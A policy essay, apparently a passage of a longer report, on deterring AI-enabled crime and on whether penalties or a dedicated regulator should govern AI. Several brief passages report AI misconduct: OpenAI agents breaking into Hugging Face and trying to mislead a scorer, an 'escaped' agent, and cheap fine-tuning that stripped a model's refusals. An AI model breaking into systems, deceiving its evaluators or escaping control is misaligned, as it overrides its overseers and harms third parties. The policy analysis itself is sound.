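In *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation* (2017), Hui, Kim and Wang used records of attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. They estimated that enforcing the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. They found no similar effect in countries that enforced the treaty but opted out of part of its rules on international cooperation. This suggests that international police cooperation deterred attackers more than the new offences did, though countries that opted out may have differed in other ways.

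Hui's university, HKUST (2017), reports that the treaty displaced some attacks to countries that had not joined it. Attacks therefore presumably fell less worldwide than in the countries that enforced the treaty.

Since then, websites called booters have begun selling attacks for a few dollars a month. Their customers include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or knock an opponent out of a video game. The FBI and its partners seized 15 of these sites in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of internet traffic and found that attacks fell only temporarily. One booter quickly resumed business at a new web address.

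*Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) studied the same operation with different data and found that attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. It also found that well-publicised court cases against people who ran or used booters had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, which suggests that publicising prosecutions may not reliably deter other hackers.

A larger operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the biggest booters, about half of those then operating. Police arrested six people in the United States and an 18-year-old in Britain. The FBI seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. Meanwhile, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) had set up fake booters, which it used to collect customers' details and warn them they were breaking the law.

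Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had worked with the police on the operation, so they had unusually good data, including records of web traffic to the seized sites. More than half of the sites seized in the first round returned, typically within a day, but they lost 80–90% of their visitors. The first round reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40%. The second had very little effect, although some operators left the market and customers began to feel less safe. Overall, the fall in attacks lasted about six weeks at most.

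It is hard to say how much of this was deterrence. Seizing a website stops its customers from attacking anyone until they find another site, whether or not they fear prison. Vu and colleagues note that customers moved to other booters after earlier operations.

An advertising campaign provides a better test, because it only warned people and took nothing away from them. Between December 2017 and June 2018, the NCA showed advertisements to people in Britain who searched online for booters, warning them that such attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

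The advertisements probably worked partly by informing customers, many of whom wrongly believe that booters are legal. They also reminded people of the police just before they committed a crime, much as a visible patrol does. An AI company could show a similar warning to a user who asks for help with an attack. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would work, and a professional criminal who knows he is breaking the law would have less reason to take notice.

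### Ransomware gangs

Ransomware is a harder test of deterrence, because the offenders are professionals and the gains are much larger. In February 2024 the NCA, the FBI and other agencies took over the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. LockBit supplied software to "affiliates", who broke into companies and shared the ransoms with the gang. The police used the gang's website to announce what they had learned about its members, and three months later named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as its leader.

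LockBit was back online within a week but did not recover its position. The NCA reported in May that its active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims worldwide paid about $814 million in ransoms in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023.

The police were responsible for only part of that fall, since more victims also refused to pay and some of LockBit's affiliates joined other gangs. But the operation seems to have damaged affiliates' trust in the gang, which the business depends on because affiliates have to give it information that could identify them. The risk of being identified may have frightened them more than the prison sentence Khoroshev faces, which he is unlikely to serve because, as far as anyone knows, he is still in Russia.

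A takedown can also provoke a gang. After the FBI seized the websites of the gang ALPHV in December 2023, its leaders told affiliates they could now attack hospitals. American officials later reported that health care had become the gang's most common target. One of the victims, Change Healthcare, processed insurance claims for much of the country, and its owner paid a $22 million ransom.

### The chance of conviction

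Nobody knows the probability, *p*, that a computer crime is punished. In 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints. Federal courts sentence roughly 5,000 people a year for theft, fraud and property damage of every kind. Even if all of them had committed their crimes online, that would be only about 6 people for every 1,000 complaints. Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated more carefully in 2018 that about 3 in 1,000 reported incidents led to an arrest or other enforcement action. Counting unreported incidents as well, it put the figure at perhaps 1 in 2,000.

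Such ratios are very rough. Many complaints do not describe a completed crime, and only about 256,000 of the 2024 complaints reported a loss of money. Dividing 5,000 by that number gives 2% instead of 0.6%. The federal figures also leave out people convicted in state courts or abroad, and most people convicted in a given year committed their crimes in earlier years.

The ratios also understate the risk to someone who commits many frauds. One gang can cause thousands of complaints, so a single conviction may account for many of them. If an offender has a 0.3% chance of conviction for each fraud and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one conviction after 100 frauds is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. However, offenders may judge their risk by the many frauds they have already got away with.

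The chance of punishment is low because offenders are often hard to identify and arrest. Investigators may trace an attack to a rented server and find that the customer paid in cryptocurrency under a false name. If they identify him, they still need a country willing to arrest him. The three men accused of imitating company chiefs to steal $129 million were in Spain and the UK, which have extradition treaties with the United States. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and China does not extradite its citizens either.

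Offenders whose governments protect them can still be arrested when they travel. Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole millions of payment card numbers, went on holiday to the Maldives in 2014, and American agents took him into custody there. In 2017 a judge sentenced him to 27 years in prison, but in August 2024 the United States returned him to Russia in a prisoner exchange. A Russian hacker who followed the case might conclude that he should avoid travelling abroad, and that even a very long sentence may end early if his government wants him back.

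### How AI changes the calculation

AI affects deterrence first by making crime cheaper. *Y* in Becker's formula is the gain after expenses, and AI reduces the expenses. Suppose the fraudster from the earlier example considers a smaller fraud that would bring in $6,000 but cost $5,000 in translators and callers. His profit would be $1,000, less than his expected penalty of $1,500, so he doesn't do it. If AI cuts his costs to $500, his profit rises to $5,500 and he goes ahead. Doubling his sentence would raise the expected penalty only to $3,000. To deter him again with the original sentence, the state would have to raise his chance of conviction from 0.3% to just over 1.1%.

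Something like this may already be happening. *Testimony of Ari Redbord, Global Head of Policy, TRM Labs* (2025), given to a House subcommittee, describes a future in which the cost of launching one more scam approaches zero. On a website TRM Labs runs for reporting scams, reports involving generative AI rose by 456% in the year to April 2025. TRM Labs sells tools against such crime, including software for tracing cryptocurrency, and some of the increase may reflect people becoming quicker to suspect AI.

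Official reports from late 2026 also point to a large increase in attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other companies' models. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled attacks had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

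The maximum sentences for hacking did not fall in 2026, so a change in the law probably doesn't explain the rise. Cheaper attacks are a better explanation. The reports can't prove it, because a single break-in at a software supplier can cause hundreds of breach reports, and Japanese officials only suspect that AI was involved in many of the breaches reported to them. The British agency thought that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, potential victims could reduce hackers' gains faster than prosecutors could raise hackers' expected penalty.

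AI may also change who commits these crimes. Someone who cannot write malicious code can now ask AI for it, as Ryuki Hayashi did in Japan. Beginners are probably easier to catch than professionals, because they make more mistakes and are less likely to have a skilled accomplice or a government that protects them. They may also be easier to deter if they have jobs or university places to lose. But a beginner who has never met a hacker with a criminal record may not think about arrest. A large increase in beginners could also leave the police with more cases than they can investigate, which would lower the chance of conviction even if each case were easier to solve.

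### What AI companies can see

A criminal who uses a commercial AI model leaves a detailed record with the company that runs it, which can include his plans, his targets and a list of what he has stolen. Crimes such as burglary do not normally produce a record like this. If companies find these records and give them to the police, criminals' use of AI could raise the chance of conviction.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how much a company can learn about the people who misuse its AI. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Chinese-speaking operators used Claude to search for security flaws and attack about 50 organisations. Anthropic concluded that they were probably in Changsha and identified two of them as undergraduates. It also knew that one was being interviewed for a job in offensive hacking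 at a Chinese security company.

In another case, a French-speaking criminal known as "frkoo" used Claude to run an operation that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and other secrets. He belonged to a loose group linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it. Skilled help from AI evidently did not make him careful. He left the address of one of his own servers and some of his passwords exposed, and he registered a web address that imitated the French national police.

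Other offenders hide better. A lone French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media organisations and think tanks using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model. He gained access to at least 14 of his 42 targets. Because the keys belonged to other people, his activity was mixed with theirs. Anthropic says stolen keys give criminals "cover" as well as free computing power.

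AI companies usually respond to misuse by banning the accounts, improving their safeguards and, where appropriate, passing information to the authorities and other companies. Bans are quick but may not last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a group that was reselling Claude access to scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer it, after one of the scientists sought help with research that could make a virus more dangerous. The operator returned within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

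It is much harder to find out what the police do with such information. Anthropic's account of the ShinyHunters group, for example, ends with Anthropic banning accounts and contacting governments, companies and victims. An investigation could take years, and a prosecutor would not have to mention that it began with a report from an AI company. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what share of criminals it detects.

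Detection alone raises the chance of conviction very little if the police can't identify the offender. Suppose a company detects 80% of the criminals who use its model and identifies a tenth of those, and a quarter of the people it identifies are convicted. The chance of conviction is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2%. Perfect detection would raise that only to 2.5%, while identifying half of the people it detects would raise it to 10%. A company could do that by checking its customers' identities more carefully, but this would somewhat reduce the privacy of the great majority who have done nothing wrong.

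Criminals can keep their AI use out of company records by running an open-weight model on their own computers. For now, this often means using a less capable model, since the best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones. If companies become much better at reporting crime, more criminals will probably accept a weaker model.

### Profit, state service and mass violence

People who commit crimes for money are the closest to Becker's calculating offender. They respond to risk, but also to opportunity, so some will choose another victim, country or kind of fraud instead of giving up. The state can also deter them by reducing the gain, for example by freezing a bank transfer before the money leaves the country. This works even on a fraudster somewhere the police will never arrest him.

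State hackers weigh the threat of punishment differently because their government pays them and shields them from foreign courts. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into American companies, and none of them has stood trial. Such charges can still restrict where a hacker travels. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at Milan's airport at the request of the United States, which accuses him of hacking for China's security ministry. The risk of arrest abroad might worry potential recruits who hope to travel. It is unlikely to change the policy of their government, which would find other recruits, and which other governments try to influence through sanctions and diplomacy rather than criminal law.

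Anthropic warns that state-backed attackers and individual criminals are getting harder to tell apart. Investigators used to take sophistication as a sign of a state-backed attack, but individuals with AI can now carry out attacks that once needed a team. A victim may not know at first whether the attacker is someone the police could arrest.

A person planning mass murder may not care about prison. Matthew Livelsberger and Guy Bartkus, who had both asked chatbots about explosives, died in the attacks they carried out in Las Vegas and Palm Springs. They had already decided to die, so no sentence could have deterred them. Such people may still care whether their attack succeeds, so the risk that the police will stop them beforehand could deter some of them. The threat of punishment may also deter people whose help they need, such as a chemical supplier who doesn't share their wish to die.

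AI companies sometimes help the police step in early. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) uses press reports to describe two cases in which Anthropic told the police about threats of violence. In August a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Dario Amodei as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the police the following Tuesday. He said he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. About six weeks later, a woman in Florida wrote that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged her messages, employees read them and the company alerted the police, who arrested her at home. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary. She now faces a felony charge.

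If she thought of Claude as a diary, she wouldn't have expected anyone to read what she wrote, so the risk of a report couldn't have deterred her. Brinsa points out that Anthropic doesn't publish its threshold for calling the police. When researchers asked, two versions of Claude said that the model itself couldn't report a conversation. That was true, but it might reassure a user who didn't know that employees could. More publicity would make the threat of a report more credible. It might also stop lonely or angry people who would never hurt anyone from confiding in a chatbot, and lead people who do intend violence to use a model that nobody monitors.

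## Could penalties do the work of a dedicated AI regulator?

Penalties could probably do most of a regulator's work on fraud and blackmail, but only part of its work on hacking. They are a poor substitute where AI might help someone make a biological weapon, because no company could pay for the damage and the attacker may not fear prison. Congress has not created a dedicated AI regulator, and the Trump administration has advised it not to. California and New York have passed laws that do some of what a regulator would do.

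### The case for relying on penalties

The venture capital firm a16z is the best-known advocate of punishing misuse instead of regulating developers. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) makes the firm's case with historical examples. No single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is still liable. Lawmakers also did not regulate the protocols that underlie email and the web. Similarly, the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer without telling manufacturers how to make hammers.

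Perault worries mainly about the cost of complying with complicated rules. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to the work, but a startup cannot, so customers may have fewer models to choose from. He also argues that rules on development fail in their aim, because they do not change whether a fraudster who uses AI is liable. He would prefer governments to train prosecutors and help agencies share what they know.

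The history is selective, because governments do regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines, where a defect can kill people before anyone sues. The hammer is also a poor comparison for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer, unlike a hammer maker, can refuse a request. The comparison fits an open-weight model better, because the developer loses control of the model once people have downloaded it.

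a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* puts "Punish harmful uses of AI" first among nine recommendations. Congress would confirm that existing criminal, consumer and civil rights law applies to AI, and the Justice Department would look for gaps. The firm also wants enforcement agencies to have the money, staff and technical expertise to bring these cases. That is a significant concession, since a government that relies on penalties without paying for investigators gets very little deterrence.

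The roadmap goes further on weapons, suggesting that a federal office could test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological attack or evading human control. The office apparently could not stop a model's release. a16z is less worried about hacking, arguing that AI adds no net risk because it helps defenders as much as attackers. The sharp rise in attacks in late 2026 makes that hard to accept, at least for organisations that are slow to improve their defences.

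Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of a16z who now directs the federal personnel office, has a different objection to regulation. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) quotes him warning against assuming "a static set of knowledge" and building rules on it that have unintended consequences. Fraud law partly supports him, because the wire fraud statute of 1952 still covers fraud committed with cloned voices, while a rule about model size or the form of a safety test would probably not last 70 years. But his argument is stronger against detailed statutes than against a regulator, which can change its rules without waiting for Congress.

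### The White House framework and the task force

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), released on 20 March, advises that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It recommends that existing agencies oversee AI in their own fields and that industry lead in setting standards.

The White House also wants Congress to strengthen law enforcement against AI scams that target vulnerable people, and to make sure that national security agencies understand the most advanced models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) suggests that strengthening enforcement probably means more money, because wire fraud law already covers such scams. The law firm thought Congress was unlikely to act soon on any of the recommendations.

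The framework would also stop states from regulating AI development, though not from enforcing their general laws. If Congress followed all this advice, neither the states nor a new federal body could set safety rules for training a general-purpose model. Existing agencies would have to do it, and none is an obvious choice. The Food and Drug Administration can assess AI in a medical device, and bank regulators can assess AI in a bank, but neither is responsible for a model that helps with both hacking and virology.

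Supporters see this as a sensible division of labour. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the reminder that existing law has no exception for AI. But Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, called the framework "light on protection" (EPIC (2026)). Davis Wright Tremaine says that dealing with several existing regulators could be more complicated for companies than dealing with one new one.

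Trump gave the next stage of the work to the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune lists its other members as Kupor; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who opposed the Rytr order. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP article, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Clayton has said it will also prevent overregulation.

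Curi reports that within the administration, Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have encouraged some oversight, while David Sacks and Michael are wary of it. The Commerce Department already runs voluntary reviews of new models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have taken part. Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, told Curi that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, but that it was too early to say.

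For now, the administration relies heavily on companies to police themselves. Shortly before he named Clayton, Trump said AI executives had signed a voluntary accord. Kupor and other officials think securities law can make outside audits and reports to company boards work almost as well as government oversight. If an auditor tells the board a model is dangerous and the company tells investors it is safe, investors can sue, and prosecutors may be able to charge fraud.

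That is a real threat, but securities law protects investors, not the public. A company that disclosed to investors that its model might help terrorists would not have deceived anyone. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face a penalty only if it also broke a law, for example by lying about its compliance.

### The case for a regulator

Supporters of a regulator worry most about harm that no penalty can undo. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that the law should oversee AI as a technology, starting with research and development, as well as its individual uses. They describe an experiment in which a model from Meta refused to tell researchers how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed the model's safeguards, and it gave them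 step-by-step advice.

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that advice is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. The experiment matters more for what it implies about timing. If someone used such a model to help release a virus, a court could punish that person and perhaps whoever removed the model's safeguards. But it could not recall the virus or the copies of the model on other people's computers. Only a decision made before the developer published the model could have kept those people from getting it.

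The people who misuse AI are often out of prosecutors' reach, while the developer may have an office in San Francisco and a lot to lose. The developer can also take precautions that users can't, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse, checking who its customers are and delaying a release. Accomplice law rarely requires these precautions, but a regulator could require them without proving that anyone at the company wanted a crime to happen.

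A regulator can only require precautions that somebody understands. Arbel and colleagues point out that models develop abilities their developers did not expect. That strengthens the case for testing models before release, though officials may miss the same abilities developers missed.

### Proposals for licences and tests

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes one of the most powerful versions of a dedicated AI regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from AI, wants Congress to turn the government's AI testing institute into an independent agency. Commissioners from both parties would run it, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and fees from AI companies could pay for it.

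Developers would need a licence to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). Data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and would have to check who their customers were. Anyone who built an application on a licensed model would need a third kind of licence, which would be approved automatically if the application closely resembled an existing one. A board of experts could order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

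The agency would also ban developers from building AI that surpassed humans at general tasks or that improved other AI systems. These bans go far beyond preventing fraud or hacking, and they would forbid much of what the leading companies now do. A reader can accept the case for safety tests without accepting the bans.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have moved from licences towards testing. In 2023 they outlined an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would instead set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories. Developers could not release an advanced model without taking part, and would have to provide information that could include the model's code. A company that broke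 the rules would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

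The law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which helps explain why lawyers doubted that OpenAI had to report the break-in. Another category of incident, for models that deceive their developers in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, might have covered the agents' attempts to mislead the scorer.

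New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down.

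Neither law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. A company can set its own threshold for unacceptable risk, but it breaks the law if it ignores, hides or lies about that threshold. Still, a prosecutor or an attorney general can now compare a company's conduct with its own written promise.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this state law with federal rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce would write the rules and receive incident reports. This official would be a dedicated regulator in most respects, although the sponsors could tell the White House that they were adding an office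 to an existing department.

The bill's requirements increase with a developer's size.

| Developer | Test over the past three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations (at any time) | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; have a yearly outside audit; register |
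| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed outside organisation assess whether its precautions are adequate |

The yearly audit checks whether a company has kept to its own framework, while the licensed assessor judges whether the framework is good enough, which the bill defines as whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

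The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe it happened. If the bill had been in force in July, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which it disclosed publicly ten days after the attack.

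A company that broke these rules would owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. Ignoring such an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

OpenAI, other companies and politicians of both parties have supported the FRONTIER Act (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), but it has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only its introduction and referral to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless both houses pass it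 by then.

### Objections to a regulator

The cost to small firms is a much stronger objection to ControlAI's plan than to the FRONTIER Act. About 100 of the advanced AI chips that Nvidia was selling in 2023 would exceed ControlAI's threshold for data centres, so many universities and modest companies would need a licence. A three-person startup that built an application on somebody else's model would need one too. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company with less than $1 billion in recent AI spending would never need an audit. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill's sponsors designed it that way to spare startups "unnecessary federal red tape".

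Under those thresholds, a secretive laboratory that spent $5 billion would avoid the audits if it had less than $50 million in revenue. Kupor's warning about static rules also applies well to this part of the bill, because the under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law before the rules applied to them.

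Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to prevent. Officials need expertise found mostly inside the companies, and some will hope to work there later. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also choose and pay their own auditors and assessors. The bill forbids payments that depend on the result, and an assessor could lose its licence if it approved inadequate precautions. But an assessor that wants to keep a customer would still have a reason to be lenient, and the bill would protect the assessor from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophe followed.

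OpenAI's support for the bill is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that keep out competitors, but this bill's heaviest duties fall on OpenAI and a few companies of similar size. Penalties are also open to political influence. Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and the FTC dropped its order against Rytr after control of the commission changed.

A regulator would also have little control over foreign open-weight models. Chinese companies publish capable ones, and an American agency could not inspect their training or force them to withdraw a model. It could order American websites to stop hosting the files, but copies would remain elsewhere. Strict American rules might lead users to switch to foreign models.

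This weakens the case for a regulator, but it does not favour penalties, because American courts have no more power than a regulator over a developer in China. If the most advanced American models reach a dangerous ability some months before open-weight ones, a regulator that tests the American models might still be able to warn hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers in advance, whereas a prosecutor cannot help them until someone has committed a crime.

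### When is the threat of paying enough?

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave a general answer in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, a company pays if it causes harm, so in theory it takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability works better than rules set in advance.

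Liability works better than regulation if companies know more than officials about their risks and how to reduce them. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check everyone. But liability fails if a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, because the company has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond its own wealth. It also fails if the company is likely to escape a lawsuit, for instance because victims can't tell who harmed them or each has lost too little to sue.

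Suppose a developer can reduce the risk of a biological attack by running a test that costs $20 million. Without the test, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model will enable an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so the test is worth the money. But the developer has only $10 billion, and there is a 50% chance that no court will connect it to the attack. Its expected payment is 0.001 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $5 million, so it saves money by skipping the test. Even if it were certain to lose everything after an attack, its expected payment would be $10 million, half the cost of the test.

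Shavell wrote about accidents, but his four conditions can also be applied to an AI developer whose customers commit crimes. The table gives a judgement on whether each condition favours penalties after harm or rules before it.

| Condition | Fraud | Blackmail | Hacking | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | Penalties | Penalties | Mixed | Rules |
| Ability to pay | Penalties | Penalties | Mixed | Rules |
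| Chance of escaping a claim | Rules | Rules | Rules | Mixed |
| Administrative cost | Mixed | Penalties | Mixed | Penalties |
| On balance | Mostly penalties | Mostly penalties | Both | Mostly rules |

**Fraud.** A voice-cloning company sees its customers' orders and complaints, so it usually knows more than an official about how fraudsters use its product. Unless it is very small, it could compensate a victim who lost $5,000. But most victims will never learn which company's software cloned the voice, and few will sue over such a sum. Thousands of small lawsuits would be expensive, but so would inspecting every product a fraudster might use. A few narrow rules, such as requiring companies to check that people have agreed to have their voices cloned, could help where victims are unlikely to sue.

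Some image generators can be used for blackmail because they make fake nudes from photographs of real people. The company behind an image generator knows whether its product will do this and can normally afford the damages, but it may avoid a claim because victims are ashamed and stay silent. Most other blackmail needs only a secret and an email account, so a regulator would have little to inspect. Criminal law against blackmailers, with specific rules for image tools, therefore seems enough without a dedicated regulator.

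Developers know their own models best, but intelligence agencies may know more about which weaknesses foreign hackers are exploiting. A developer could pay damages for a break-in at one company, but it might not be able to if hackers used its model to help shut down hospitals or a power grid across a region. Attackers hide which tools they used, so victims will often have nobody to sue. Lawsuits need expensive technical evidence, and a regulator would need to repeat its tests as models improved, so neither approach is clearly cheaper.

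**Weapons.** Federal officials may be better than developers at judging how much a model's answers would help an attacker, because the government has secret information about pathogens and nuclear weapons that developers cannot lawfully obtain. No developer could pay for the harm a pandemic would cause. After a mass killing, investigators would try very hard to find out which model the attacker had used, and they might succeed if a company had kept his conversations. They would be less likely to succeed if he had run an open-weight model and destroyed his computer. Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation because attacks are so rare, but testing a few dozen models a year costs very little compared with the possible harm.

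The people who commit these crimes meet Shavell's conditions for effective liability less well than developers do, because they often have no money and a good chance of not being caught. This is the usual reason for threatening them with prison instead of damages.

### When should the law step in?

In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), Shavell considers when the state should intervene. It can physically prevent a dangerous act, punish the act whether or not it causes harm, or wait and punish only the harm. The advantage of waiting is that nobody is punished for an act that causes no harm. But harm is rarer than the dangerous acts that lead to it, so a penalty for harm has to be much larger than a penalty for the act to deter people equally well.

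In the example of the $20 million test, a penalty for harm would have to exceed $40 billion, four times the developer's total assets, because the developer has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of paying it. If skipping the test were itself a violation, and an auditor had an 80% chance of noticing, a penalty above $25 million would be enough, since 0.8 × $25 million is $20 million. The developer can easily pay that, so the threat is credible.

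The same arithmetic gives a rough way to judge the fines under the FRONTIER Act and in California. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, the fine for a single violation would reach $25 million in 25 days. One violation at California's maximum of $1 million would cost the developer far less than the test, so the fine alone would not persuade it to run the test. It might still do so to protect its reputation, or because it feared a separate fine for each promise it had broken.

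Punishing an act, rather than the harm it causes, works only if the state can tell in advance that the act is dangerous. Officials know that releasing an untested model is riskier than releasing a tested one, but they may not know which tests matter. If they require the wrong tests, developers will each spend $20 million on useless testing, whereas a penalty for harm would leave them free to find better tests.

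Prevention is for cases where no threat of punishment is enough, such as when an attacker expects to die. Examples include screening purchases of synthetic DNA and issuing a suspension order to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Systems that use both

Shavell concluded in 1984 that regulation and liability usually work best together. Regulation can set a minimum standard, and the threat of liability gives a company with unusual risks a reason to do more. He also warned against letting a company escape liability just because it followed the rules, since the rules may not cover the particular danger it poses.

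American banking has combined penalties and regulation for decades. Banks must check who their customers are, report suspicious transactions, keep records for five years and run a programme against money laundering. These rules let prosecutors use a bank's neglect as evidence against it. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, prosecutors could show that it had left trillions of dollars in transactions unmonitored, and that criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to several authorities.

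Without a legal duty to monitor, much of that neglect would have been merely bad management. A voice-cloning company that never reads its complaints is in that position today. A duty to read complaints, keep them and report the serious ones would let a regulator penalise the company for ignoring them. It would also make it harder for managers to say they did not know what a customer was doing.

However, the banking rules are expensive. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, far more than investigators could follow up, because firms that fear a penalty for missing something will report almost everything. The FRONTIER Act should produce far fewer reports, because it covers only serious incidents at a small number of developers.

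Aviation law shows that a prosecution can depend on a regulator's existence. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the Justice Department charged the company in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a flight-control system. If Boeing had not needed the FAA's approval, prosecutors would have needed a different charge.

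The Boeing case reflects poorly on both regulation and criminal penalties. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, a familiar example of a regulator's dependence on industry. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former test pilot, and a jury acquitted him. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against the company at the government's request, after Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion.

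Airlines and pilots also have a reason to report mistakes. Since the 1970s NASA has collected confidential safety reports on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA generally does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar arrangement for AI could reduce the risk that criminal liability makes companies secretive. For example, a developer that reported an escaped AI agent within 72 hours might avoid a civil penalty for the escape.

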